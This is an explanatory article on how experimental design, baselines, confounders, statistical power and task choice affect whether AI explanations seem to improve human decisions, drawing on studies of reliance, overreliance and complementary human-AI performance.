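# How study design affects whether AI explanations appear to help human decisions

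## What does an experiment on AI explanations compare?

Artificial intelligence systems now advise people on medical diagnoses, loans, bail and legal questions, and many display an explanation next to the answer. An explanation is anything that accounts for the answer, such as highlighted words in a document, a heatmap over an X-ray, a similar past case or, with language models, a paragraph of written reasons. Designers add explanations mainly in the hope that people will follow the system when it is right and notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this in many experiments, with conflicting results. In some experiments, people who see explanations make better use of the advice. In others they accept more of the bad advice, and in many the explanations make little difference.

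The experiments differ a great deal. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 100 papers and found tasks as varied as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, answering law school admission questions and counting jellybeans in a picture. Some of the conflict in results may therefore come from the experiments rather than the explanations.

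### The groups

For example, a legal assistant might have to compare a non-disclosure agreement (a contract that obliges someone to keep information secret) with the statement "The recipient may share the information with outside consultants." The legal assistant has to decide whether the statement agrees with the contract, contradicts it, or concerns something the contract does not discuss. An AI system has processed the same contract and gives the answer "contradicts", which is called the label. Below the label, the system explains that clause 4 limits disclosure to employees and consultants are not employees, so the contract forbids the sharing. This paragraph is reasoning text, one kind of explanation.

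Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, ran experiments on this task, though their explanations were highlighted words and the training examples that had most influenced the AI's answer. Their participants had a degree in administration and law, worked in legal roles, and had at most seven minutes per statement.

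To find out whether the paragraph helps, an experimenter might recruit 400 people and randomly assign each to one of four groups. The first group works alone. The second sees only the label (the label-only condition). The third sees the label with the system's confidence, say "82% sure", and the fourth sees the label with the paragraph. Everyone judges the same contracts, and the experimenter scores their judgments against answers that experts set beforehand. Random assignment spreads careful and careless readers roughly evenly across the groups. The experimenter can also compare the groups' scores with the AI's own score on the same contracts, which requires no participants.

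Each pair of groups answers a different question:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Person alone and label only | The effect of having the AI's answer at all |
| Label only and label with confidence | The effect of the confidence figure |
| Label only and label with explanation | The effect of the explanation, including any hint of certainty it carries |
| Label with confidence, and the same plus an explanation | What the explanation adds to a cheap number |
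| Person alone and label with explanation | The label and the explanation together, with no way to divide the credit |

The comparison in the last row is the most likely to mislead. If the AI is reasonably accurate, people who see its label will usually do better than people who work alone, whatever text comes with it. The comparison in the fourth row is a much harder test. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used it in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where 1,626 people judged beer reviews, book reviews and law school admission questions with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than people alone on every task. Explanations brought no significant gain over the label with its confidence, but they would have appeared to help if they had been compared only with people working alone.

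### Following the AI, rightly and wrongly

Reliance means following the AI's label in the final decision. It is something a person does, and Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, keep it apart from trust, which is an attitude: an assistant short of time may follow a system without trusting it much. Suppose "contradicts" is the right answer. If the assistant accepts it, good; if the assistant rejects it, that is underreliance. Now suppose "contradicts" is wrong, because clause 9 makes an exception for consultants. Accepting it is overreliance. Appropriate reliance is accepting right labels and rejecting wrong ones. (With three options the assistant can also reject a wrong "contradicts" and pick another wrong answer, a case that never arises in yes-or-no tasks.)

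An average score can hide which of these things happened. Schoeffer and colleagues work through ten yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right on seven. Somebody who follows it seven times may get all ten right, by following exactly the seven good recommendations, or only four, by spending all three refusals on good ones. They also work out what to expect from a person who cannot tell good recommendations from bad. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases and the person follows it in a share *A*, then

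expected accuracy = *A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*).

If *p* is 70%, a person who follows half the recommendations gets 50% right, and one who follows 90% gets 66% right. An explanation that only raised compliance from 50% to 90% would therefore raise accuracy by 16 percentage points.

Something like this can happen in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with four conditions, explanations in plain language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they changed how readily people followed the advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

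There is a further difficulty with overreliance. Most researchers measure it as agreement with wrong labels, yet an assistant who overlooked clause 9 unaided would have answered "contradicts" anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by having people answer once before the advice and once after it. They then counted only the cases where the first answer and the label differed in correctness, and computed two rates:

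- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer;
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person stayed with the right answer.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment used a very simple design. Some 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the participants saw only the AI's label, and the other half saw the label plus highlighted words. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% with the label only and 38.9% with highlights, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was nearly the same (71.9% and 69.5%). Schemmer and colleagues also report that highlights improved performance, since people who had them gained 2.5 points over their own first answers while the others lost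 1.6. This finding deserves some caution because the final scores, 56.3% with highlights and 53.9% without, did not differ significantly. More than a point and a half of the four-point gap in improvement also comes from the first answers, which were less accurate in the highlights group before it saw any advice.

The two ways of counting can give very different figures for the same behaviour. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 contracts. The assistant makes the same mistake unaided on 8 of them and sticks to it. On the other 12, the assistant starts out right but switches to the AI's answer 3 times. Overreliance is 11 out of 20 (55%) if counted by agreement, but 3 out of 12 (25%) if counted by switches. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the first kind of definition, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' and two used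 a third. Like Schemmer and colleagues' definition, the third classifies every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, but it sorts them by whether the AI's influence did good or harm.

Another standard is complementary performance, which a person and an AI achieve when they score higher together than either does alone. If the assistant alone gets 70% right, the AI alone 80% and the two together 77%, the AI has helped the assistant, but the firm would do better to let the AI decide. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern throughout the earlier studies they examined. In one, on fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, people with the AI 74.6% and the AI alone 87.0%. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that the joint answer can also differ from both the person's initial answer and the AI's. For example, an assistant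 who leaned towards "aligns" may read the AI's "contradicts", go back to the contract and settle on "not discussed".

Studies use "appropriate reliance" in different senses, so it helps to check which one a paper means. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the phrase for complementary performance, so they conclude that their participants did not show it, even though the highlights made them better at taking good advice.

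### Three levels of evaluation

All of this assumes that people are making decisions, but much research on explanations involves neither people nor decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations into three levels in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*.

The cheapest kind of evaluation involves no people. A researcher measures a formal property that is supposed to make an explanation good. For highlights on a contract, that might be sparsity, meaning how few words the system marks. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this approach fits best where experiments with people have already validated the kind of model in question. It may also be the only option where a method is immature or where experiments on people would be unethical.

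At the middle level, real people do a simplified task. The researcher might show them two paragraphs about the same contract and ask which is the better explanation. Participants might instead read the contract and an explanation and predict what the AI will answer, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. Or they might say what would have to change in the contract for the AI to answer differently. Lay people can do these tasks, so the experimenter can afford many more participants. But the task is no longer the real decision. Someone can always predict correctly when the AI will answer "contradicts" without knowing whether that answer is true. An easier task that replaces the real decision is called a proxy task, although Doshi-Velez and Kim used that phrase only for evaluations without people.

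At the top level, real people do the real task, such as lawyers deciding about contracts or doctors diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim want experiments at this level to include an additional comparison with explanations written by human experts, to see how much a good explanation could help. They allow a shortened version of the task because experts are expensive and busy. The contract experiments belong at or near this level because they used real agreements and legally trained participants, though the clients were imaginary and no real case was at stake.

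Doshi-Velez and Kim meant the levels to complement each other. Researchers should use results from real tasks to learn which simplified tasks keep the essentials, and a formal measure is useful only if it tracks what happens in practice. Whether a given proxy does so has to be tested.

### Confounders and effect modifiers

Suppose 200 people judge short contracts. The 100 who see only the label get 70% right, and the 100 who also see the paragraph get 78%, so the effect is 8 percentage points. Short contracts are easy, but both groups judged the same ones, so the length of the contracts can't explain the difference.

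Contract length can change the size of the effect. If the experimenter repeats everything with forty-page contracts and the groups score 60% without the explanation and 61% with it, the explanation raises scores by 8 points on short contracts but only 1 point on long ones. Contract length is then an effect modifier, a condition that changes the size or direction of an explanation's effect. The 8-point gain still holds for short contracts, but it would be wrong to promise it to a firm that handles long ones.

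Researchers can study a modifier by varying it separately from the explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did this with four conditions. Participants received the AI's advice either fused into one recommendation or decomposed into parts, and each form came either with or without an explanation. The 2.1-point gain was for fused advice, and the 3.8-point gain was for decomposed advice.

A confounder is something that differs along with the explanation and could itself produce the difference in results. Suppose the label-only group gets labels from an older model that is right 70% of the time, while the other group gets labels and paragraphs from a newer model that is right 85% of the time. Suppose also that the question is yes-or-no, and that everybody ignores the paragraph and follows the label in 80% of cases, whether it is right or wrong. By the formula above, the first group will score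 62% and the second 71%. The experimenter would credit the explanation with a nine-point gain that came entirely from the newer model's more accurate labels. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it evens out the people in the groups, while the experimenter decides what each group sees.

An explanation's length can also affect the result. A paragraph takes time to read, and a person who spends longer on a contract may do better for that reason alone. To test this, a third group could see the label and an equally long neutral summary of the contract. If the label-only group scores 70%, the summary group 75% and the explanation group 76%, the reasons themselves add about one point. Whether length counts as a confounder depends on the claim. A firm deciding whether to show the explanations can count the full six-point gain, because the extra reading comes with them. Someone claiming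 that the AI's reasons help people should exclude the five points that also appear with the neutral summary.

In the contract experiments, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues ran five versions of their task and measured how far people with the AI fell short of the AI alone, using the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The shortfall was 17.0 points in the first version, which showed only the AI's label and confidence, and 9.6 in the fourth, which added highlights. This 7.4-point difference can't be attributed to highlights alone, because the fourth version also added a "don't know" option, an imagined role and track record for the participant, and feedback after each decision. Another version had all of those but no highlights, and its shortfall was 10.7 points. That leaves about one point for the highlights, and even some of that may have another cause, because people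 who saw highlights also got a second try at the question.

Comparisons between experiments are even harder to interpret. Suppose one team finds that highlights help lay people judge hotel reviews by 6 points, and another finds that written reasons make lawyers do 1 point worse on contracts. These results don't show that highlights beat written reasons by 7 points, because lay people on hotel reviews might gain 6 points from either kind of explanation, and lawyers on contracts might lose 1 from either. In that case, both teams have reported their own result correctly, and the kind of explanation makes no difference. Task and participants could only modify the effect within each experiment, but they confound the comparison between the two because they changed together with the explanation and nobody assigned them at random. Separating their effects requires an experiment that gives both kinds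 of explanation to both kinds of people on the same task, not a closer reading of the two papers.

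## How far do published results disagree, and compared with what?

Researchers can't tell from two conflicting papers which of their many differences mattered, but they can calculate the average effect of explanations across a large collection of papers. They do this with a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Because experiments score people in different units, the analyst first divides each difference between groups by the standard deviation of the participants' scores, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. This gives a standardised effect, written *g*. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

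### The averages

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* ("XAI" means explainable AI), pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Each decision in these studies was either right or wrong. The explanations were of three older types: feature attributions, such as highlighted words; similar examples; and counterfactuals, which state what would have to change in a case for the AI to answer differently. Haag's averages therefore don't cover paragraphs of written reasons.

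Two other meta-analyses address the broader question of whether people do better with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with non-generative AI. The same researchers then built a system in which AI agents find new papers, read them and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 run covered 1,955 effects from 420 papers, all on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*).

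| Source | Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | AI with explanation, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag | AI with explanation, against AI without explanation | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI, against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI, against the better of person and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
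| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with AI, against person alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with AI, against the better of person and AI alone | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

Only the second row measures what an explanation adds. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an explanation adds about one point, while the AI and its explanation together add about five compared with no help. The two figures come from partly different studies, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give an exact result, but most of the benefit evidently comes from the AI's answer.

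Even the one point may be an overestimate. Haag graded each study's risk of bias, meaning flaws that could distort its result, such as unclear random assignment or the removal of participants after assignment. The added effect of explanations was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the four high-risk studies, the average falls only slightly, to 0.07, but it is no longer statistically significant (interval from −0.01 to 0.15).

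Haag also found no significant difference between types of explanation. The averages were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples (interval −0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (interval −0.26 to 0.21). These intervals are wide, so Haag could easily have missed a real difference. The conclusion that explanation type "does not systematically affect" performance is stronger than these figures justify.

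Schemmer and colleagues had first attempted such an average in 2022. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decision making, they drew 44 studies from nine papers and found explanations more effective for text than for tables of data. They too found only a small gain over AI advice without explanations, and it was not statistically significant. Haag attributes the lack of significance to the small number of papers.

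The two broader meta-analyses test explanations less directly, by comparing gains in experiments that included them with gains in experiments that did not. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found a gain over people alone of 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without, and suggested that researchers put less effort into studying explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

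Neither result isolates the effect of the explanation, because each compares different experiments that also differ in other ways. In the newer data, gains over people alone were also larger where the AI was better than the person at the task, and where the participants were not crowdworkers (people paid for small online jobs). Researchers who study AI with explanations may also tend to use stronger models or recruit professionals. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis for future experiments and did not correct for the number of conditions they tested.

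### One score, three verdicts

The choice of comparison group can change the verdict within a single experiment. On beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| Person with the AI's label and confidence | 89% |
| Person with label, confidence and highlighted words | 88% |

People with highlights scored 6 points above people alone and 4 points above the AI alone, but 1 point below people who had the label and confidence without highlights. That last difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

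Bansal and colleagues chose the stricter baseline because most models can produce a confidence figure, and a model tends to be wrong more often when that figure is low. Providing a reliable figure takes some work, since their own model's confidence was unreliable until they corrected it using a separate set of reviews, but it is still much easier than providing a good explanation.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared people deciding alone, people given an AI's prediction, and people given the prediction with an explanation. The explanations were simple rules listing the facts that determined the AI's prediction. Participants judged either whether someone had a high income, based on census data, or whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. Each of the six resulting groups had 50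 people, and each person judged 50 cases.

On the income task, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, people did better than people working alone when they saw predictions with explanations (p < 0.001) or predictions without explanations (p < 0.01). The two groups with AI did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, where the AI was right about 69% of the time and people alone 64%, there were no significant differences. The comparison with predictions alone makes it much more likely that the AI's predictions were useful for income and added little for reoffending. Without that comparison, the results would have looked like evidence that explanations help with income but not with reoffending.

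Alufaisan and colleagues also expected explanations to help more people beat the AI's own accuracy. Only 14 of the 200 people who received AI advice did so, ten who saw only its predictions and four who also saw explanations. These numbers are too small to show that explanations did harm, but they don't support the expectation.

Studies can also compare people using an AI with the AI alone, and the result varies with the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface for two tasks, detecting fake hotel reviews and classifying photographs of birds. The AI was 73% accurate on both. On the reviews, people using the AI scored 69%, 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI. On the birds, they scored 90%, better than both people alone (81%) and the AI.

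### Many differences at once

Studies differ in more than their comparison groups. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tabulated eight earlier experiments on explanations of language systems and found notable variation in the model, the kind of explanation, the measurements, the baseline and the dataset, as well as in the outcome. Feng and Boyd-Graber had trivia experts and novices play a quiz game with help from a search system. González and colleagues asked people to accept or reject the AI's answers, whereas most researchers ask people to make their own decisions. Joshi and colleagues showed people an explanation without the AI's answer and counted how many then corrected a mistake. Only some of the eight experiments compared explanations with a display of the AI's confidence.

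Eight experiments are too few to separate the effects of five design features. Even if each feature had only two options, there would be 32 combinations, and eight experiments could cover at most a quarter of them. If the experiments with favourable results all used hotel reviews and a baseline without confidence, those two features would be confounded, and no statistical adjustment could separate their effects.

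Studies with the same recorded features can also differ. In the literature that Lai and colleagues surveyed, "recidivism prediction" sometimes means a yes-or-no answer about the next two years and sometimes an estimate between 0% and 100% in steps of ten. A table of studies would probably give both tasks the same entry.

### How much disagreement would chance produce?

Results would differ somewhat even if every team ran exactly the same experiment. Suppose 20 people see an AI's label and another 20 see the label with an explanation. Everyone judges 10 cases, and about 60% of the answers are right. Each group then supplies 200 answers, and the difference between the groups has a standard error of

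√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points.

The standard error is roughly how far a measured difference typically lands from the true one. By the usual convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, here 9.6 points. For an experiment to have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

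(1.96 + 0.84) × 4.9 = 13.7 points.

An explanation that raised accuracy from 60% to 70% would be very valuable, and this experiment would miss it about half the time.

Now suppose the explanation really raises accuracy by 3 points, and 100 teams run this experiment. In about 27 of the experiments, people with explanations will do worse than people without them. About nine teams will find a significant benefit, and each of these will report a gain of at least 9.6 points, more than three times the true gain. If journals prefer significant results, readers will see a few large gains and perhaps some failures to replicate them. They may then look for a difference in design to explain the conflict, even though every team ran the same experiment.

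The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that everyone is equally skilled. If people's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error rises to 5.7 points, and an effect must be at least about 16 points to be found 80% of the time. Adding people then helps more than adding cases. With 1,000 answers per group, the standard error is 3.8 points if 20 people in each group judge 50 cases each, and 2.6 points if 100 people judge 10 each.

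Studying how people respond to the AI's mistakes takes even more data. If the AI is right on eight of the ten cases, each group of 20 people gives only 40 answers to wrong labels. If people follow half of these labels, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The explanation would have to change overreliance by about 31 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

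Published experiments are often too small to reliably detect the effects they study. Alufaisan and colleagues recruited 300 participants to have a better than 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. If the true benefit of adding an explanation is Haag's average of 0.09 standard deviations, a comparison of two groups of 50 has only about a 7% chance of producing a significant result. In about one in three such comparisons, the group with explanations would do worse. Raising the chance of a significant result to 80% would take roughly 1,900 people per group.

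A null result from a precise experiment is more informative. Bansal and colleagues had about 100 people per group, each judging 50 reviews, and the standard deviation of individual scores on beer reviews was only 5 or 6 points. By the same kind of calculation, the true effect of the highlights on accuracy for beer reviews is roughly between a loss of 2.5 points and a gain of half a point. This rules out a large benefit on that task but is compatible with Haag's average of 0.09 standard deviations, which here is about half a point.

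Meta-analysts have a standard way to measure how much of the variation in results goes beyond chance. They divide each result's distance from the average by that result's standard error, square it, and add up the squares. If the true effect were the same everywhere, the total should be about one less than the number of results. Haag had 68 results comparing explained AI with unexplained AI, so chance alone would give about 67. The actual total was 133, so about half the variation exceeds what chance would produce.

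Most of this excess came from five results. When Haag removed them, the total was 73, against an expected 62, and chance could easily produce that gap. Removing extreme results always makes the rest look more consistent, and about three of the 68 results would probably have been that extreme by chance. Still, the analysis suggests that much of the published disagreement over what explanations add is noise.

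The experiments do disagree when the comparison is with people working alone. The total there was 266, against an expected 37, probably because an AI's answers help much more on some tasks than on others. A review that mixes the two comparisons would therefore show a large conflict about "explained AI", most of it unrelated to the explanations.

### What pooling can and cannot repair

Pooling studies greatly reduces sampling error. Haag pooled data from 7,706 participants and estimated the added effect of explanations at between 0.01 and 0.16, a much narrower range than a typical experiment with 50 people per group would give.

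Haag excluded 82 reports because they had no control group of people working alone or with unexplained AI, which left 27. Some of the remaining studies with an unexplained-AI group showed people the AI's confidence and others did not, but Haag treated these groups as one baseline. The average of 0.09 therefore mixes the gain from adding explanations to the AI's label alone with the gain from adding them to a label and confidence. If explanations help partly by giving people clues about how certain the AI is, the second gain would be smaller.

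Pooling also carries over errors in the original papers and bias in which results get published. In both the 2024 and 2026 data of Vaccaro and colleagues, smaller experiments showed larger gains over people alone. This could be because small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished, though small experiments may also differ in the tasks or people they use. Haag found no such pattern in either comparison. Analysts can also make mistakes when they summarize papers. Haag writes in an appendix that Bansal and colleagues found that explanations improved performance over AI-only support, but they found no significant improvement. This error may not have affected Haag's averages, which are calculated from the means and standard deviations.

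An average can also hide effect modifiers. If explanations raise accuracy by 5 points in half of all settings and lower it by 3 in the other half, the average gain is 1 point, which describes neither half. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that explanations might matter more with some kinds of AI than with others, but they did not have enough studies to test this, even with 106 experiments.

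## Does the choice of task and setting decide the result?

Running nearly the same experiment on two tasks can show whether the task matters. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Persuasion Paradox*, using visual puzzles and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of shapes that follow hidden rules, with one cell missing. The solver picks the missing cell from eight options. Each logic question has a short argument and four possible answers.

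The participants were university students in scientific and technical subjects, with 20 in each group. Everyone answered ten questions and earned 10 shekels for each right answer. In both experiments, the AI's label was right on six questions and wrong on four. Cohen and colleagues got this mix by running the AI models on a larger set of hard questions and choosing ten, without altering any labels.

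| What participants saw | Accuracy on puzzles | Accuracy on LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | no such group |
| Label only | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Label and reasoning text from a language model | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Label and the AI's probability for each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| Label and heatmap of the picture | 55.0% | no such group |
| Label and reasons written by LSAT experts | no such group | 55.5% |

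On the puzzles, the label more than doubled accuracy, and nothing added to it brought a significant further gain. Accuracy was 3.5 points higher with the reasoning text, which is less than one standard error for groups of this size. On the LSAT questions, accuracy was 24 points higher with the text, or about five standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Students who read the text scored 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. This would be complementary performance if students working alone score lower than 72.5%, which they probably do, but the experiment had no such group.

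### Catching the AI's mistakes

Cohen and colleagues also measured how often people agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they rejected a wrong label and chose the right answer. Because six of the AI's labels were right and four were wrong, accuracy is 0.6 times the first rate plus 0.4 times the second. For the students who read reasoning text on the LSAT questions, that is 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%.

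| Group | Agreement with right labels | Recovery from wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, reasoning text | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT, label only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT, reasoning text | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT, expert reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues concluded from the first two rows that fluent explanations stop people from noticing errors. The finding is based on 13 recoveries in one group and 30 in the other, out of 80 decisions about wrong labels in each. They have since withdrawn much of the claim. According to *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), an essay on the blog SmarterArticles, they posted a revision on 18 August with a new title and without the word "persuasion". In the revision, the differences in recovery between the four groups with AI support are not significant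 (p = 0.055).

The April version had reported p < 0.001 for recovery, but that test covered six groups, including the students who had no AI and a hypothetical policy modelled by Cohen and colleagues. Under this policy, the AI decided whenever its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and a student decided otherwise. The policy would have reached 69.5% accuracy, more than any group of students, but it reused the answers of the 20 students who saw probabilities, so the test counted those students twice.

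Another problem with the tests is that Cohen and colleagues report the same statistic for accuracy and recovery, both on the puzzles (50.55) and on the LSAT questions (22.30). Two different measures would hardly ever produce identical values, so at least one in each pair is probably wrong. The accuracy gain on the LSAT questions is large enough to be credible despite the likely error, but the gain in recovery, from 22 cases out of 80 to 38, is less certain.

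### More than the task changed

It would be natural to conclude that reasoning text helps with verbal problems and not with visual ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest a reason, which is that a reader has to translate a verbal account of a puzzle back into shapes and positions, while an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words. But they also warn that their experiments can't isolate this factor, because several other things changed along with the task:

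- **The model.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the text for the puzzles, and ChatGPT-5, a later model, wrote the text for the LSAT questions.
- **The instructions.** Cohen and colleagues asked Claude to explain the best option in three or four lines. They asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on every option. A student with a wrong LSAT label could therefore also read something about the right answer.
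- **The number of options.** Someone who rejects a wrong label and guesses will be right one time in seven on a puzzle and one time in three on an LSAT question. Recovery rates of 16.2% and 47.5% are therefore not directly comparable.
- **The probabilities.** On the puzzles, they came from DCNet, a small neural network trained on such puzzles, and were often spread over several options. ChatGPT-5 simply stated its confidence when asked, and it was often very confident in wrong answers. Probabilities may have looked useless on LSAT questions because these particular ones gave so little warning.

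The puzzle experiment also has a confounder, because Cohen and colleagues chose the ten puzzles for each group separately, according to which model supplied the labels. Students who read reasoning text got puzzles on which Claude was right six out of ten times, while those with probabilities or heatmaps got puzzles on which DCNet was right six out of ten times. The label-only group got five of each kind. If Claude's four mistakes were more tempting than DCNet's, recovery would have been lower in the reasoning-text group even if nobody had read the text.

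It is hard to credit the task alone, because Bansal and colleagues had also used LSAT questions and found no significant gain from explanations over a label with confidence. Cohen and colleagues took their expert reasons from that earlier study. Bansal's team had shortened explanations from a commercial preparation guide to at most two sentences and written their own for the wrong options. In the new experiment, these reasons again made no clear difference, with 55.5% accuracy against 47.0% for probabilities. Accuracy reached 72.5% with ChatGPT-5's text on the same kind of question. Within the LSAT experiment, the source of the explanation therefore seems to have mattered a great deal.

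### The cost of checking

A more general explanation for these differences is the effort needed to check whether the AI is right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort it takes against what they stand to gain. If so, overreliance is often a sensible way to save effort rather than a fixed bias in human thinking.

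The contract example shows how this works. Suppose a wrong answer costs the firm £50 and the AI is wrong in 10% of cases. Following it blindly costs £5 per contract on average, so a check that always caught the mistake would be worth £5. If the assistant's time costs £30 an hour and a full reading takes 20 minutes, checking costs £10 and isn't worth it. If the explanation points to clause 4 and the assistant can settle the question there in four minutes, checking costs £2 and is worth it. In general, checking pays when

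error rate × cost of an error > cost of checking.

The same explanation can therefore change behaviour in one setting and not in another. If the AI's error rate falls to 2%, the check is worth only £1, and the assistant is better off skipping it. If the explanation is as long and difficult as the contract, the check still costs £10, so the assistant will skip it again. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which people worked with an AI on a reading comprehension task. They could check its work by doing the task themselves or by examining its summary and explanation. Helena Vasconcelos points out that both were equally hard, so it was unsurprising that people accepted the AI's answer.

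Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes, in five experiments with 731 people. Participants received a simulated AI's answer about which exit a maze led to, and the researchers varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much a right answer paid. All three affected overreliance. Mazes suit the idea well because finding the way through a large one takes a long time, while checking whether a path someone else has drawn runs through a wall, which would make the answer wrong, takes seconds.

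Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, apply similar reasoning to the whole literature. They argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Even an explanation that faithfully describes how the AI works might not do this. They also think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. For instance, an AI predicting whether a defendant will reoffend can list prior arrests, but a judge can't use that list to verify the prediction.

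This account fits Cohen and colleagues' results fairly well. When a sentence says what is wrong with an LSAT option, the reader can quickly check the objection against a particular step in a short argument. To check a sentence such as "the number of triangles rises by one in each row", the reader still has to count triangles. With the text, students caught more errors on the LSAT questions. They would have caught fewer if it had simply made them more trusting.

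But someone who already knows that an explanation helped can always say that it must have been easy to check. To test the account on a new task, researchers need to measure the effort of checking separately before they look at the effect on decisions. They could, for example, time people who have been told to verify each answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes come closer to such a test because the researchers set the difficulty themselves.

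The account also doesn't distinguish checking an explanation from checking an answer. In the contract example, the AI's explanation is that clause 4 limits disclosure to employees. The assistant can confirm this in a minute, but will then accept a wrong label if clause 9 makes an exception for consultants. A valid path through a maze proves that the exit is right, but a true statement about one clause of a contract proves little until the reader has looked for exceptions. The explanation doesn't make that search easier, and may even discourage it by making the matter look settled.

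### Which tasks can test reliance at all

If results depend this much on the task, researchers need a principled way to pick one. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues propose five criteria for datasets of language tasks:

1. The task has a real application, with people who want the AI's output and act on it.
2. The inputs are realistic.
3. The cases take people notable effort, or people are bad at them.
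4. Something undesirable could happen as a result of working with the AI.
5. The AI is good enough to be worth consulting, but not so good that it could do the task without human oversight.

Popular datasets fail these criteria in different ways. One includes a question about what a waiter will do at the end of a meal, which people can answer without an AI. Another has people judge whether a health claim is true but gives them a professional fact-checker's report on that claim, which wouldn't exist yet for a new claim. A third contains laptop reviews that average 15 words, so people can see at once whether a review is positive and don't need to rely on the AI.

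Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues applied the criteria to 53 English-language datasets used to study explanations. Thirty had a real application and realistic inputs, and 25 took notable effort or were hard for people. The 17 that met both conditions are suitable for studying reliance and complementary performance. Only six of those involved more than low risk, and two of the six had problems in the data. The researchers recommend the remaining four, which cover the contract task, finding what clinical trials show about a treatment, checking scientific claims against research papers, and predicting the outcomes of Indian court cases.

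Some of these judgments are rough. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues estimated effort from the average length of the text, and counted anything up to 272 words, about a minute's reading, as easy unless people also performed badly. They acknowledge that the fourth criterion isn't necessary for measuring reliance, but include it because trust involves accepting some risk and mistakes matter more in risky tasks.

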